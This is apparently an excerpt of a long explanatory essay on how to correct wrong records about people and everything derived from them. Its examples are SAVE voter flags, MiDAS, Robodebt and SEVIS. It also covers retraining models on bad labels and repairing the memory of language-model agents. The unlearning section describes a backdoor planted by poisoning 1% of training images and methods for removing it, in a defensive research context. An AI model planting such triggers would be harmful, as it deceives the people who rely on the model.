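By October 2025, Missouri had SAVE results for about 6,000 voters whose citizenship it had some reason to doubt. In early November, US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS), which runs SAVE, wrote to Missouri and four other states that some of the people it had flagged were citizens, and attached amended results. USCIS had found the mistake itself and told the direct recipients within weeks.

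The Privacy Act may not have required the letter. Its duty to notify covers corrections an agency makes through the procedure for individual requests, but USCIS had found these errors by improving its own searches. This is a serious gap for AI systems because their operators will often discover a fault affecting thousands of people before any of them complains.

The amended results were still badly wrong. Missouri used them for the lists it sent to counties that month, and told the counties to temporarily block the people listed from voting while the state checked. In Boone County, the second name on a list of 74 belonged to a man whom the county clerk's staff had helped to register at his naturalisation ceremony.

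Some weeks later, a state official asked USCIS why a voter the agency had flagged in October now came up as a citizen. USCIS replied that it had since gained access to passport data. In early January, Missouri sent revised lists and told counties to restore everyone SAVE had flagged in error. St. Louis County's list fell from 691 names to 133, and Boone County's from 74 to 33.

Missouri officials handled three versions in about three months, and the state said even the January lists might not be final. A correction notice needs a date and a clear statement of which version it replaces. Otherwise, a clerk who comes back from holiday to two emails could apply them in the wrong order and suspend people the state had just cleared.

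Zuzana Kocsisova, a St. Louis resident who became a citizen in 2019, was on the first list but not the January one. She heard about both from a reporter. A right to have notices sent on request, like the one in the credit law, would not help someone who doesn't know she was listed.

### Nine months in Texas

Texas ran more than 18 million names through SAVE, announced in October 2025 that it had found 2,724 potential noncitizens, and left the counties to investigate them. Counties wrote to people asking for proof of citizenship, and generally cancelled the registrations of those who didn't answer within 30 days. The state didn't tell counties until 29 July 2026 to reinstate people whose citizenship its own records confirmed, The Texas Tribune reported.

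By then most counties had long since finished. The Gilmer Mirror's *Legal ruling blocking Trump hunt for noncitizen voters* (2026) quotes Chris McGinn, who runs the association of county election officials, as saying they had "kind of wiped their hands of it". He estimated that in smaller counties 75 to 80 per cent of the people on the lists had already come off the rolls because they hadn't replied in time. Nobody had a count for the whole state.

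The state reported in September that 578 of the 2,724, or 21 per cent, were citizens, according to the press release quoted in Raw Story's *Extreme errors plague red state's effort to smoke out noncitizen voters* (2026). Passport information that reached SAVE after the state's first run proved the citizenship of 506 of them. USCIS had evidently started using passport data by the time it answered Missouri, so Texas could probably have found many of the 506 by running the same names again that winter. The lists in the county offices did not change as the federal database became more accurate.

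Contreras (2026) reported in *Texas and feds announce noncitizen voting charges against seven people* that the state also referred 117 people for investigation. That leaves about 2,000 people in neither group. Some had stated on their forms that they were not citizens, and county staff had registered them anyway. Others may be citizens who never opened the letter. In Denton County, officials could establish the status of only 26 of 84 flagged voters. Twelve of those 26 were citizens, and the elections administrator suspected that most of the 84 were too.

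Texas already had a second source of evidence, because its Department of Public Safety, which issues driving licences, keeps copies of people's citizenship documents. The state's elections director, Christina Adkins, told county officials in May that the state hadn't checked there at first because the department itself uses SAVE, according to The Texas Tribune (2026). She was right in principle to avoid counting one database twice, but the department also had the documents. When the state did ask, the check took six weeks, and the counties heard about it six weeks later.

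Each organisation in the chain expected another to do the checking. The head of SAVE said it was up to the states to decide what to do with its answers. The Texas secretary of state's office said it was not an investigative agency. Several county officials told reporters that they hadn't thought to ask the licensing department, and the state had not told them to.

In June 2026 a federal judge blocked the rebuilt system, but the order didn't recall the copies it had sent out, and investigations of roughly 24,000 people already flagged could continue. As a lawyer for the ACLU put it, "It doesn't go backwards in time." In September the Supreme Court let the government use the system again (Joffe-Block, 2026, *The Supreme Court revives a controversial data system for citizenship checks*).

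A USCIS official told a conference that voters whom SAVE flags are also referred to Homeland Security for possible criminal investigation. A county clerk who restores a registration doesn't withdraw the referral, so someone has to send the investigators a separate correction.

*Disputed federal tool used to check voter citizenship is unreliable* (Nissenbaum, 2026) reports that the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank, studied four jurisdictions and concluded that SAVE performs poorly as the sole test of citizenship but has value as a first screen. *After DHS flagged possible noncitizen voters* (News From The States, 2026) reports that 22 per cent of the people flagged were citizens. A screen with that many false alarms can be useful if the person who receives the list knows how old it is and checks each name again before acting, but Texas's counties received very little besides a list and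 a deadline.

### Ten recipients, sixty copies

SAVE's errors travelled in two steps, from the federal government to a state and from the state to its counties. Suppose that a source sends an error to ten recipients and each passes it to five more, which makes 60 copies. Suppose also that each correction notice succeeds 90 per cent of the time, independently of the others, and that a recipient that misses the notice can't pass it on.

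Of the ten first-hand copies, one stays wrong on average. A second-hand copy is corrected only if two notices in a row succeed, and the chance of that is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81 per cent. So on average 19 per cent of the 50 second-hand copies, or 9.5, stay wrong, which brings the total to 10.5 out of 60. The chance that all 60 notices succeed, and so every copy is corrected, is 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.2 per cent.

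A 90 per cent success rate for each notice is a reasonable assumption. A notice has to reach the right organisation, get to someone with the authority to act, lead that person to the entry and result in a change. If each step works 97 per cent of the time, the notice succeeds about 89 per cent of the time.

| Method | Copies still wrong, on average | Chance that all 60 are right |
|---|---|---|
| The source tells its ten recipients, and they tell nobody | 51 | None |
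| Each recipient tells its own five | 10.5 | 0.2% |
| The source tells all 60 directly | 6 | 0.2% |
| Each recipient tells its own five, with a second attempt after any failure | 1.1 | 55% |
| The same, with up to three attempts | 0.1 | 94% |

The first row is roughly what the Privacy Act guarantees, since the Act binds only the agency that made the correction, not the organisations further down the chain. Telling all 60 recipients directly lowers the average number of wrong copies, because one missed notice no longer keeps five others from getting the correction, but it doesn't improve the chance of a complete correction. It also requires the source to know about recipients it never dealt with.

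Contacting recipients a second time makes the biggest difference, but the agency needs replies to know whom to contact again. Without a reply, it can't tell whether the recipient corrected the entry or deleted the email. The agency should therefore ask each recipient to confirm what it changed and whom it told, and treat a missing reply as a failure.

The figures for repeated attempts overstate the chance of success if notices fail for a lasting reason. If a collection company has closed the mailbox that the agency uses, a third email will fail like the first two, and the five organisations that received the data from that company won't learn of the error. The agency then has to phone the company or write to the five organisations directly. Writing to them directly is much easier if the agency's contracts already require recipients to report whom they share data with.

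### When the recipient keeps the entry

A recipient may disagree with a correction notice and not act on it. Suppose the debt collector replies that it has its own reasons to suspect the woman, because she ignored three phone calls and the housing authority turned her down. The housing authority refused her in April because of the flag, so the refusal is not evidence against her. She didn't answer the calls, but the collector made them only because the flag had put her in its "pursue first" group, and plenty of honest people don't pick up when a debt collector rings.

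Sometimes the recipient knows more than the sender. If the collector had a forged payslip the agency had never seen, it would be foolish to make the collector clear her because the agency's model had been wrong about something else. A rule that forced every recipient to copy every correction would also spread mistaken corrections, and Missouri's November lists rested on a correction that was far from complete.

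A fair rule would let a recipient keep an entry only if it records a reason that doesn't depend on the withdrawn judgement and tells the person what that reason is. The entry should then name the recipient as its source. "Suspected fraud (benefits agency)" is false after June, whatever the collector thinks, because the agency no longer suspects her. The agency could enforce this rule on recipients under its contracts by refusing to send more data to any that ignore it. It would have less power over recipients abroad, such as the Canadian and Australian authorities that received exports from the US watchlist in Ibrahim's case.

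Some recipients of the SAVE lists were sceptical of the original flags. The election board in the city of St. Louis followed its lawyer's advice not to change the flagged voters' status. In Anderson County, Texas, a clerk gave people repeated chances to respond because she didn't want to remove citizens and look "stupid". The late corrections did much less harm in such places because officials hadn't yet acted on the error.

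### Asking the source every time

These notices are necessary because recipients keep copies. The housing authority could instead store only the woman's claim number and query the agency before each decision. After the deletion in June, its next query would return no flag, so nobody would have to notify it. With 60 users on such a system, the agency would make one correction instead of sending 60 notices.

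If users queried the source live instead of storing copies, new errors would spread as quickly as corrections. If the agency adds a wrong flag at ten in the morning and removes it at three in the afternoon, a nightly feed never sends it out, but with live queries everyone who checks the record in between sees it. A fault in the source's own calculations, like the server change that caused faulty scores at Equifax for three weeks, reaches all users at once. Stored copies can also help expose a fault. If a register receives 30,000 flags on Monday and 300,000 on Tuesday, its staff can compare the two and may call to ask what happened.

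Live queries have other drawbacks. The agency would learn from each query that the woman had applied for a flat, which it has no need to know. The housing authority would have no record of the answer it got in April unless it saved one, and she may need that record to challenge the refusal. The source can also become unavailable. The government paused some of SAVE's features after the June ruling against it, so a state that wanted to rerun its old list that summer may have been unable to.

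For a fraud register, the best option is probably to let recipients keep copies that expire. If a flag lapses after 30 days unless the agency renews it, an error lasts a month at most, even if the correction notice fails. The 10.5 wrong copies in the calculation would disappear by themselves. But each copy has to keep the original expiry date. If the housing authority copies the flag on day 29 and starts its own count of 30 days, the error lasts nearly two months, and each further copy extends it.

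However, true flags also lapse. If the agency's feed broke down for a month, the register would lose every fraudster on it. That risk would be unacceptable for a list of suspected terrorists, but it is easier to accept for housing applications, where the authority can ask the agency again before refusing anyone.

Querying the source again before a harmful step is worthwhile even when recipients keep permanent copies. Texas could have run its list of only 2,724 names through SAVE again before counties cancelled any voter registrations. That would have spared the people whose passport data had arrived by then.

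## Reopening decisions made on the wrong record

By July the housing authority has deleted "On fraud register" from the woman's tenancy file, but she still has no flat. Its software read the flag in April and issued a refusal. The software doesn't review old refusals when a flag is removed, and another family now lives in the flat. Debts, arrests and penalties also remain after the record behind them is corrected. A debt stays payable until the creditor cancels it, and a penalty stands until an official or a court sets it aside. Appeal deadlines often run from the date of the decision, so they can expire before anyone finds the error.

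### The order of work

The benefits agency and the organisations that received the flag should take these steps in order:

1. List the decisions that used the flag. The register's log may show that the housing authority looked the woman up in April, but only the authority's files show what it did next.
2. Stop the decisions that are still doing harm. The debt collector, for example, should stop phoning her.
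3. Decide each case again without the flag, using somebody who has the authority to reach a different result.
4. Restore what she lost, such as her place in the housing queue and the extra rent she has paid since April.
5. Correct the records that the decisions created.

An organization should stop acting on the original decision before it reviews it, because a review can take months. If the collector pauses collection for six weeks and then finds that she does owe money, it has lost very little.

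The authority's last step, and the easiest to forget, should be to withdraw the refusal itself and give the applicant a letter confirming this. Otherwise, if the next landlord asks on a form whether anyone has refused her a tenancy, she has to answer yes, and the landlord won't learn from her answer that the refusal was a mistake.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Between 2013 and 2015, Michigan used a $52 million computer system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), to identify unemployment fraud. The state accused tens of thousands of people through the system, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024). It later admitted that no human had double-checked the system's conclusions and that MiDAS had also imposed large fines automatically.

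The state's unemployment agency first estimated that this had affected more than 40,000 people, according to MIRS's *Judge Gives Final OK To UIA Fraud Lawsuit Settlement* (2024). The lawsuit that Grant Bauserman and others brought in 2015 ended with compensation for about 3,000, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024). The State of Michigan's *Settlement of Civil Rights Class Action Alleging False Accusations of Unemployment Fraud* (2022) explains that a 2019 ruling by the state's supreme court had reduced the number of people eligible. Claimants had six months to notify the state, which the court counted from when the agency took their money, so the deadline could pass before the state had admitted any error.

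The state agreed to pay $20 million in October 2022. A judge gave final approval in January 2024, and the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024) promised payments for economic loss and hardship by the end of March. Carr reports that the 3,000 would get back more than the agency had wrongly claimed from them. That is a good result for the people it covers, although they waited more than eight years for it. (Others had got refunds earlier, when the agency reviewed its own fraud findings.)

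### Robodebt and the settlement that came undone

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from about July 2015 to November 2019, took a person's income from tax records, averaged it evenly over a period, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits. Suppose a man earned A$13,000 in the first half of a year, then lost his job and claimed benefits in the second half, correctly reporting no income. Averaged over 26 fortnights, his pay comes to A$500 a fortnight, so he appears to have hidden A$6,500 of income during the 13 fortnights when he earned nothing.

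He then had to explain the discrepancy. If he didn't, the scheme turned it into a debt, which the government could take from his later benefits, tax refund or bank account. The scheme automated the matching and averaging without using a predictive model, and left the person to disprove the result.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). While the scheme was running, a tribunal that heard individual appeals repeatedly rejected the income averaging behind the claims. Those rulings helped the people who had appealed, but the government kept using the method against everyone else.

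In November 2020 the government agreed to repay the A$751 million and add A$112 million in interest, as The Conversation reports. A court approved that settlement in 2021, but on an incomplete record. A public inquiry later released thousands of documents that the claimants' lawyers had never seen, and these supported a new allegation that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had recklessly ignored the possibility. Two claimants applied to appeal. In June 2026 Justice Beach set aside the 2021 approval, with the government's consent, and approved a larger settlement that the two sides had signed in September 2025.

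The government will pay up to A$548.5 million on top of the earlier sums: A$475 million in compensation, A$13.5 million in legal costs and up to A$60 million to run the scheme. A company that financed the litigation receives A$35 million of the compensation. The amount each person can claim depends on what happened to their debt.

| The debt | What the person can claim |
|---|---|
| Based wholly on averaging, and the government collected some of it | A$1,750 without evidence, or an individual assessment |
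| Recalculated properly, and lower than the sum collected | The same |
| Recalculated properly, and at least as high as the sum collected | A$1,000 with evidence of harm, or an individual assessment |
| Based partly or wholly on averaging, but the government collected nothing | The same |
| Based on income details that the person sent in reply to a Robodebt letter | Nothing |

People who are individually assessed can receive up to A$50,000 for psychiatric illness, as well as compensation for other losses. The settlement also covers people who became mentally ill after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to that death. The court expects the fixed payments to finish by February 2027 and the individual ones by the end of July 2028, nearly nine years after the scheme stopped.

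The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) warned that anyone who did not register by 6 March 2026 would get no compensation. Justice Beach later admitted people who had registered by 15 May, and reinstated 531 who had opted out of the case. SBS counts about 125,000 registered claimants, fewer than a third of the 433,000. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* says the notice went out by post, email, text message or online inbox. Some of those who didn't register may have had little to claim. Others may have ignored the notice because, after Robodebt, a text about money from the benefits agency isn't easy to trust.

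### Fifteen minutes for 735 students

SEVIS is the US government's database of foreign students, and universities treat it as the record of whether a student may stay. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security began checking nearly 1.3 million students against a national crime database, which also lists missing persons and people arrested but never charged. Andre Watson, a senior official, described the process when Judge Ana Reyes questioned him in the US District Court for the District of Columbia (*Transcript of Hearing on Motion for Preliminary Injunction or Summary Judgment*, 2025). Software ran the names in batches and produced about 16,000 hits. Ten to twenty employees, helped by contractors, cut these to about 6,400 and sent them to the State Department, which revoked more than 3,000 visas.

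On the afternoon of 1 April, Watson sent the State Department a list of 735 students. The department replied in less than 24 hours. It asked how to prioritise revoking the valid visas, and asked Homeland Security to terminate the SEVIS records of the students who had no valid visa. Fifteen minutes later, a Homeland Security official ordered the termination of the records of everyone on the list. People approved each stage, so the process was much less automated than MiDAS, but they did so far too quickly to have considered each student.

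The government later found 23 cases in which it had matched the wrong person. That figure greatly understates the errors because it counts only mistaken identities. Akshar Patel, who brought the case before Reyes, was the man in the crime database, but his entry was for a reckless-driving case that had been dismissed. The government was wrong to treat that entry as a breach of the rules for students.

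Patel's SEVIS record gave "failure to maintain status" as the reason for termination, chosen from a drop-down menu. The government's lawyer admitted that it was the wrong choice. He stressed that he was only guessing, but thought somebody had picked it because no other option came with a text box for the database hit. Homeland Security's website told students terminated for that reason to apply for reinstatement or leave the country immediately. The lawyer told the court that Patel had been in the country lawfully all along.

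Students filed more than 100 lawsuits, and judges in at least 23 states temporarily reversed the terminations in more than 50 of them, according to Reader Supported News' *Trump Administration Reverses Abrupt Terminations of Foreign Students' US Visa Registrations*. On 25 April the government restored everyone's record. In May a judge in California barred the government from undoing the restorations anywhere in the country, and he kept that ban when he revised other parts of the order in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Doe v. Trump*.

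Restoring a student's record did not undo all the effects of its termination. In March 2026, the US District Court for the District of Columbia ruled in *Bushireddy v. Lyons* for a student whose shoplifting charge had been dismissed. Judge Sparkle Sooknanan noted that SEVIS can't delete its event history, so the termination remains visible beside the restoration. The student's visa also remained revoked. She could stay in the United States, but if she went home to see a sick relative, she would need a new visa to return. In July 2026, the same court found both problems in another student's case, *Mashatti v. Lyons*.

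The day after the restorations, Homeland Security issued a policy that allows officials to terminate a student's record because the State Department has revoked the visa, according to the American Institute of Physics' *Visa and immigration policy*. The State Department had revoked these students' visas after receiving Homeland Security's own list, so officials could use the revocations to terminate the same records again if the California order did not prevent it. A challenge to the revocations themselves has survived a motion to dismiss, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Student Visa Revocation Challenge Survives Dismissal*.

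### Everyone at once, or one at a time

In the student cases, Mansi Bushireddy sued on 11 April and got a temporary order ten days later, which is very quick for a court. Four days after that, the blanket reversal reached thousands of students who had never hired a lawyer. Sooknanan wrote that only students with the means to sue had been able to do so.

A blanket reversal can also undo decisions against people who deserved them. Students can lose their status if they are convicted of a violent crime with a possible sentence of more than a year, and some of the 6,400 students may have had such a conviction. But the government could still act against those students under the proper rules.

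Suppose the housing authority discovers that it refused 1,000 applicants because of fraud flags, 800 of them wrongly. Assume that a reviewer spends three hours on each file and gets 95 per cent of cases right, and that 30 per cent of people ask for a review when invited, roughly the share that registered for Robodebt compensation.

| Method | Wrong refusals still in force | Sound refusals reversed | Hours of review |
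|---|---|---|---|
| Review those who apply | 572 | 3 | 900 |
| Review every file | 40 | 10 | 3,000 |
| Reverse all 1,000 | 0 | 200 | None at first |

Inviting applications leaves nearly all the harm in files that nobody opens. The method looks accurate to the reviewing staff because they make few mistakes in the files they do open. People with good cases may apply more often than others, which would improve the figures in the first row, but people who have moved or given up may not hear of the offer.

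Reversing every refusal here is better than doing nothing unless wrongly reversing a refusal does more than four times as much harm as leaving a wrong one in place. It plainly doesn't for housing applications, since the authority can check the 200 again before it houses anyone, but it might for a no-fly list. The choice also depends on the method that caused the errors. Averaging could not prove a debt for anybody, so there was no point in reviewing 433,000 files one by one. If a sound procedure has gone wrong only where a clerk mistyped a date, the authority should review only those files.

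### Replaying the database without the error

Security researchers have worked on a similar problem, because a break-in also leaves false data that later operations may use. *Intrusion recovery for database-backed web applications* (Chandra, Kim and colleagues, 2011) describes WARP, a system for undoing the effects of attacks such as a script hidden in a wiki page that runs in the browser of the next person who opens it. Once an administrator installs the fix for the security hole, WARP rolls back the affected parts of the database and runs later requests again with the fix in place, preserving users' legitimate changes. On MediaWiki, the software behind Wikipedia, keeping the necessary records reduced the number of requests the server could handle by 24 to 27 per cent and took 2 to 3.2 gigabytes of storage a day.

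The same group extended the idea to services that exchange data. Their system, Aire, passes repairs from one service to the next, even if some servers are unavailable when the repair starts. *Asynchronous Intrusion Recovery for Interconnected Web Services* (Chandra, Kim and Zeldovich, 2013) reports that Aire recovered from four realistic attacks, one modelled on a flaw in Facebook's login system. Aire used 19 to 30 per cent more processor time on a question-and-answer site and stored 6 to 9 kilobytes for each request. It automates much of what correction notices do by email, but the other organisations must run compatible software and accept the repairs.

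Before it changes anything, an organisation may want to know what would have happened if the record had been right. *Efficient Answering of Historical What-if Queries* (Campbell, Arab and Glavic, 2022) describes a program that lets users change a past operation and see the result, such as a shop's revenue if it had charged $6 more for shipping. The program reruns the history as a set of queries and skips updates and data that can't affect the answer. It builds on a technique called reenactment, which needs the code of every past update and the time it ran, according to *Debugging Transactions and Tracking their Provenance with Reenactment* (2017). An authority that keeps only its current data can't use this technique.

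Replaying the database alone can give a wrong answer. In an example based on *Ultraverse* (Ko, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), Alice has $500 in the bank. An attacker sends $100 of it to Bob, and then Alice pays somebody $50. The bank's program calculates each new balance and stores it in the database, so the log contains "set balance to 400" and "set balance to 350". If the bank deletes the theft and replays the rest, the database stores 350 again. The right answer is 450, but the replay doesn't run the bank's program, which did the subtraction.

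Ultraverse avoids this by having programmers write such calculations inside the database. It also reruns only the operations that depended on the bad one, which made it between 10.5 and 693.3 times as fast as rolling back and replaying everything. The housing authority would have to rewrite its software to get that benefit.

Software can't reconstruct what a housing officer thought. If the officer saw the flag in April and then judged the woman's references to be thin, the log shows the refusal but not how the flag affected the officer's opinion of the references. Asking the officer now doesn't settle it either, because the officer knows how the case turned out and may want to defend the decision. The Dutch government had the same problem with OxRec.

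A replay also cannot undo other people's actions. It might assign the flat to the woman, but the family living there signed a lease in good faith. The authority can use the replay to work out what it owes her, but it then has to provide that in some other way.

### Would she have got the flat?

The legal "but-for" test is whether the result would have been different without the error. Applying it means setting the false match to zero in the earlier provenance formula and also accounting for everything the formula leaves out. Suppose the authority had six flats in April and ranked the applicants by need.

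| What else was true in April | Result without the flag | What the authority should do |
|---|---|---|
| She ranked fourth, and the flag was the only ground for refusal | An offer | Give her the next suitable flat and pay her extra costs since April |
| She ranked ninth | No offer | Restore her place in the queue, with her original date |
| She owed rent, which is enough for a refusal by itself | A refusal | Remove the flag from the stated reasons and tell her |
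| She ranked fourth, and her only debt was a repayment demanded because of the flag | An offer | Disregard the debt as well, then do as in the first row |
| An officer weighed the flag against her references | Unknown | Have another officer decide, without seeing the flag or the refusal |

The test goes wrong if the authority applies it to one error at a time. Suppose a second agency had also flagged her by mistake. Either flag alone would have blocked her, so each agency could claim that its mistake made no difference. The authority has to remove all the known errors together before it asks whether they made a difference.

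Where the answer is unknown, the authority should have to show that it would have refused her anyway. It chose to rely on the flag and it holds the file, whereas she can't prove what an officer would have thought. The drawback of this rule is that some people will get flats they would not otherwise have got. That seems fair when the alternative is to let the woman's refusal stand because the authority's notes have gaps.

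Some cases are harder because the error leads officials to something true. Suppose the mistaken flag made the benefits agency check her bank account, which it would not otherwise have done, and the agency found wages from a job she had never mentioned. The debt would still be real, and the agency could fairly recover it while withdrawing the flag. Under the Robodebt settlement, people who answered an averaging letter with accurate income details get nothing for a similar reason, because the letter prompted the calculation but the debt does not rest on averaging. A complete review therefore has to cover both whether the error caused the decision and whether sound evidence supports it now.

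### Evidence from an arrest that should not have happened

The US Supreme Court considered this problem in *Herring v. United States* (2009). In 2004 Bennie Dean Herring went to a sheriff's department in Alabama to collect something from his impounded truck. An investigator who knew him asked a clerk to check for warrants, and a neighbouring county's computer showed an active one. Officers arrested him and found methamphetamine in his pocket and a pistol in the truck, which an earlier conviction barred him from owning. Within about fifteen minutes the neighbouring county's clerk discovered that a court had recalled the warrant five months before, but nobody had updated the computer.

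Without that entry, there would have been no arrest, search or evidence. The Supreme Court nevertheless ruled 5–4 that prosecutors could use the drugs and the gun. Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that courts exclude evidence to deter police misconduct. In his view, excluding it over one careless record-keeping mistake, remote from the arrest, would deter too little to justify letting a guilty person go free. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued in dissent that the threat of losing evidence gives police a reason to keep their databases accurate.

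Correcting a wrong database entry therefore may not undo a conviction that began with it. But Roberts left room for excluding evidence if police had recklessly maintained a warrant system or knowingly made false entries in it, and suggested that routine, widespread errors might also justify exclusion. A police force that keeps arresting people on face matches it knows to be unreliable would find it harder to argue that the next false arrest was an isolated mistake.

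## Correcting models that learned from the error

In January the benefits agency trains a new fraud model on the previous year's cases. Each row of the training file contains facts about one claimant, such as rent, wages and household size, and a label, "fraud" or "honest", which the model learns to predict. If staff built the file from a copy of the flags saved in May, the woman is still labelled "fraud".

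A flexible model may memorise her row and give her a high score because its training data paired her facts with the label "fraud". It may also raise the scores of people who resemble her. If her label raises a stranger's score from 0.89 to 0.91, the agency flags the stranger too.

The agency makes this more likely if it uses its own flags as labels, because the new model then learns to imitate the old one, including its mistakes. A caseworker's finding is a much better label. Since a caseworker checked the woman's documents in June, staff can change her label to "honest". If the agency had withdrawn the flag only because nobody could verify it, staff should leave her row out, because they wouldn't know whether she was honest.

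### Two districts with the same amount of fraud

Even correct labels can mislead a model if the agency investigates some people more than others. Suppose 5 per cent of claimants commit fraud in each of two large districts, North and South. The agency starts with ten genuine fraud cases on record in each district, plus two wrong flags in North. Every year it carries out 400 investigations, 300 of them in the district with more recorded cases, and the investigators never make a mistake.

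| Year | Investigations (North, South) | New cases | Cases on record | North's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | | 12, 10 | 55% |
| 1 | 300, 100 | 15, 5 | 27, 15 | 64% |
| 2 | 300, 100 | 15, 5 | 42, 20 | 68% |
| 3 | 300, 100 | 15, 5 | 57, 25 | 70% |

After three years, North appears to have more than twice as much fraud as South. Deleting the two wrong flags leaves 55 cases in North and 25 in South, so most investigators still go to North. The 45 cases investigators added in North are all genuine, and nobody should delete them.

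In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign and Friedler proved that this can happen when police software learns from the crimes that officers discover. The software keeps sending officers back to the same neighbourhoods, whatever the true crime rate. Crimes that the public reports weaken the loop but can't entirely remove it. The *Oxford Handbook on AI Ethics Book Chapter on Race and Gender* (2019) describes the same pattern in PredPol, a commercial system that directed police to predominantly Black neighbourhoods, where new arrests then became training data.

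Ensign and Friedler's remedy is to change the model's input data, which works even if nobody can see inside the model. The benefits agency could count cases per investigation, since 15 out of 300 and 5 out of 100 are both 5 per cent. It could also investigate some claimants at random each year. That would bother more honest people, but it would give the agency figures that the model had not influenced.

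### Four repairs

If the agency finds the woman's wrong label only after training, it has four options.

| Repair | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Correct the label and retrain fully | The new model never saw the wrong label | A full training run and new tests |
| Retrain only the affected part | The same | Part of a run, but only if staff designed the model for it |
| Adjust the trained model approximately | Usually none | Little computing, but careful tests for damage |
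| Override the output for her | No flag from that system while the block lasts | Very little, but it helps nobody else |

The best-known design for partial retraining is SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues published in 2021. Suppose the agency divides 100,000 rows into 20 groups, trains a small model on each and averages their scores. It trains each model in five batches and saves a copy after every batch. If the woman's row is in the fourth batch of group seven, staff return to the copy saved after the third batch, correct her label and continue training from there. They don't need to retrain the other 19 models, because her row wasn't in their training data.

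This saves less work as the number of errors grows. Fifty errors scattered at random would affect about 18.5 of the 20 groups on average (20 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰)). Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, note that such methods become much less efficient as the number of deletions grows. Each small model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which can make it less accurate. A fraud model trained on a table this size probably takes minutes or hours to train, so the agency might as well retrain it fully. Partial and approximate repairs matter more for models that take weeks to train.

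None of the first three repairs guarantees the woman a low score. The original model gave her 0.91 before anyone had used her as an example of fraud, because her data resembled that of people with fraud on their records. Retraining removes the influence of her label, but she still resembles those people, so the new model may score her just as high. She therefore needs the override (the suppression record described earlier) whatever the agency does to the model.

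### When most of the bad labels are still hidden

Researchers developed machine unlearning mainly for privacy requests, where somebody specifies exactly which data to remove. An agency that discovers bad labels has usually found only some of them. Goel and colleagues coined the term "corrective machine unlearning" for repairing a model when only some of the bad data may have been identified.

Researchers spoiled part of a set of training pictures and identified between 10 and 100 per cent of the spoiled ones for each repair method. They then measured how well the repaired model classified new pictures of the affected kinds. In one test, they put a small white pattern in the corner of 500 pictures, 1 per cent of the set, and gave them all the same label. The model learned to give that label to any picture with the pattern. In another, they swapped the labels on half the cat pictures and half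 the dog pictures.

When the researchers had identified fewer than 80 per cent of the bad pictures, retraining without those pictures did not reduce the white pattern's effect, because the new model learned the same error from the bad pictures that remained. With the cats and dogs, retraining helped steadily more as the researchers identified more of the swapped labels.

An approximate method called Selective Synaptic Dampening did better on the white pattern. It weakens the connections in the model that matter far more to the known bad examples than to the rest. With only 10 per cent of the bad pictures identified, it removed the pattern's effect, but overall accuracy fell by about nine percentage points on one set of pictures. It did not correct the model's confusion between cats and dogs. The researchers found that a few connections carried much of the pattern's effect, while the confusion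 was spread more widely.

The cats and dogs are the better comparison for mistaken records about people. Goel and colleagues point out that this sort of mislabelling can happen when labellers misread their instructions, which is how Ibrahim got on the no-fly list. On medical scans with only two possible labels, a method that pushes the model away from the wrong answer worked well even when the researchers had identified few of the bad scans, because there was only one other answer. That result is mildly encouraging for fraud models, although the test also used a planted pattern.

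Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues (2025) showed in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* that the harm from bad labels left in the data also depends on whether the errors share a pattern. Randomly mislabelled pictures do little harm beyond the pictures themselves, but when the errors share a pattern, the model can relearn it from a few remaining examples and apply it to pictures it has never seen.

A method called REM adds spare neurons to the model, steers the influence of the bad data into them and then removes them. One model repaired with REM classified 81 per cent of the corrupted pictures correctly, compared with 54 per cent after retraining and 35 per cent with no repair. These figures are averages over three kinds of error and ten levels for the share of bad data identified. Accuracy on clean pictures was about 90 per cent whether the model was repaired with REM, retrained or left alone.

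*MUBox* (2025) was less encouraging about approximate repairs. It found that their success varied greatly with the type of attack and its settings, even assuming that the owners had identified all the bad data. One method kept its accuracy when removing 2,500 mislabelled pictures but not when removing 5,000. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) presents a method for owners who no longer have the training data. The method needs only a sample of corrupted examples to estimate how the errors changed the model, and then subtracts that change.

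Goel and colleagues' warning about retraining therefore still holds, while the alternatives have improved. The results come from image classifiers, so the percentages may not apply to fraud scores. But an agency that retrains a model after finding only half of the errors that follow a pattern should expect the retrained model to repeat that pattern.

### Agents that keep notes

Some AI systems retain information about people without retraining. Suppose the housing authority uses an assistant built on a language model, which saves notes and retrieves them for later tasks. In April it reads the register and writes "on fraud register". A week later it summarises the file as "high-risk applicant, ask for a guarantor". If staff delete the April note in July, the summary stays and keeps influencing the assistant's advice. An assistant that searches the register each time would retrieve the corrected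 entry, provided its search index is up to date.

In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?*, Chae, Luo and colleagues (2026) corrected a false fact in an agent's memory and then asked it 462 questions. The agent got 90.7 per cent right when its memory still held an old conclusion drawn from the false fact, and 99.6 per cent when they had removed that conclusion.

The harm depends on what other evidence the agent can read. *MemDoctor* (2026) reports that distorted memories raised the rate of wrong answers by 68 percentage points when the agent had no other evidence, but by only 10 points when other records or pictures supported the right answer. People with few other records are probably the most exposed. An agent's memory can also become unreliable without an attacker. In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway* (2026), an agent that wrote new records in good faith from what it had read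 ended up with a memory that was 99 per cent false.

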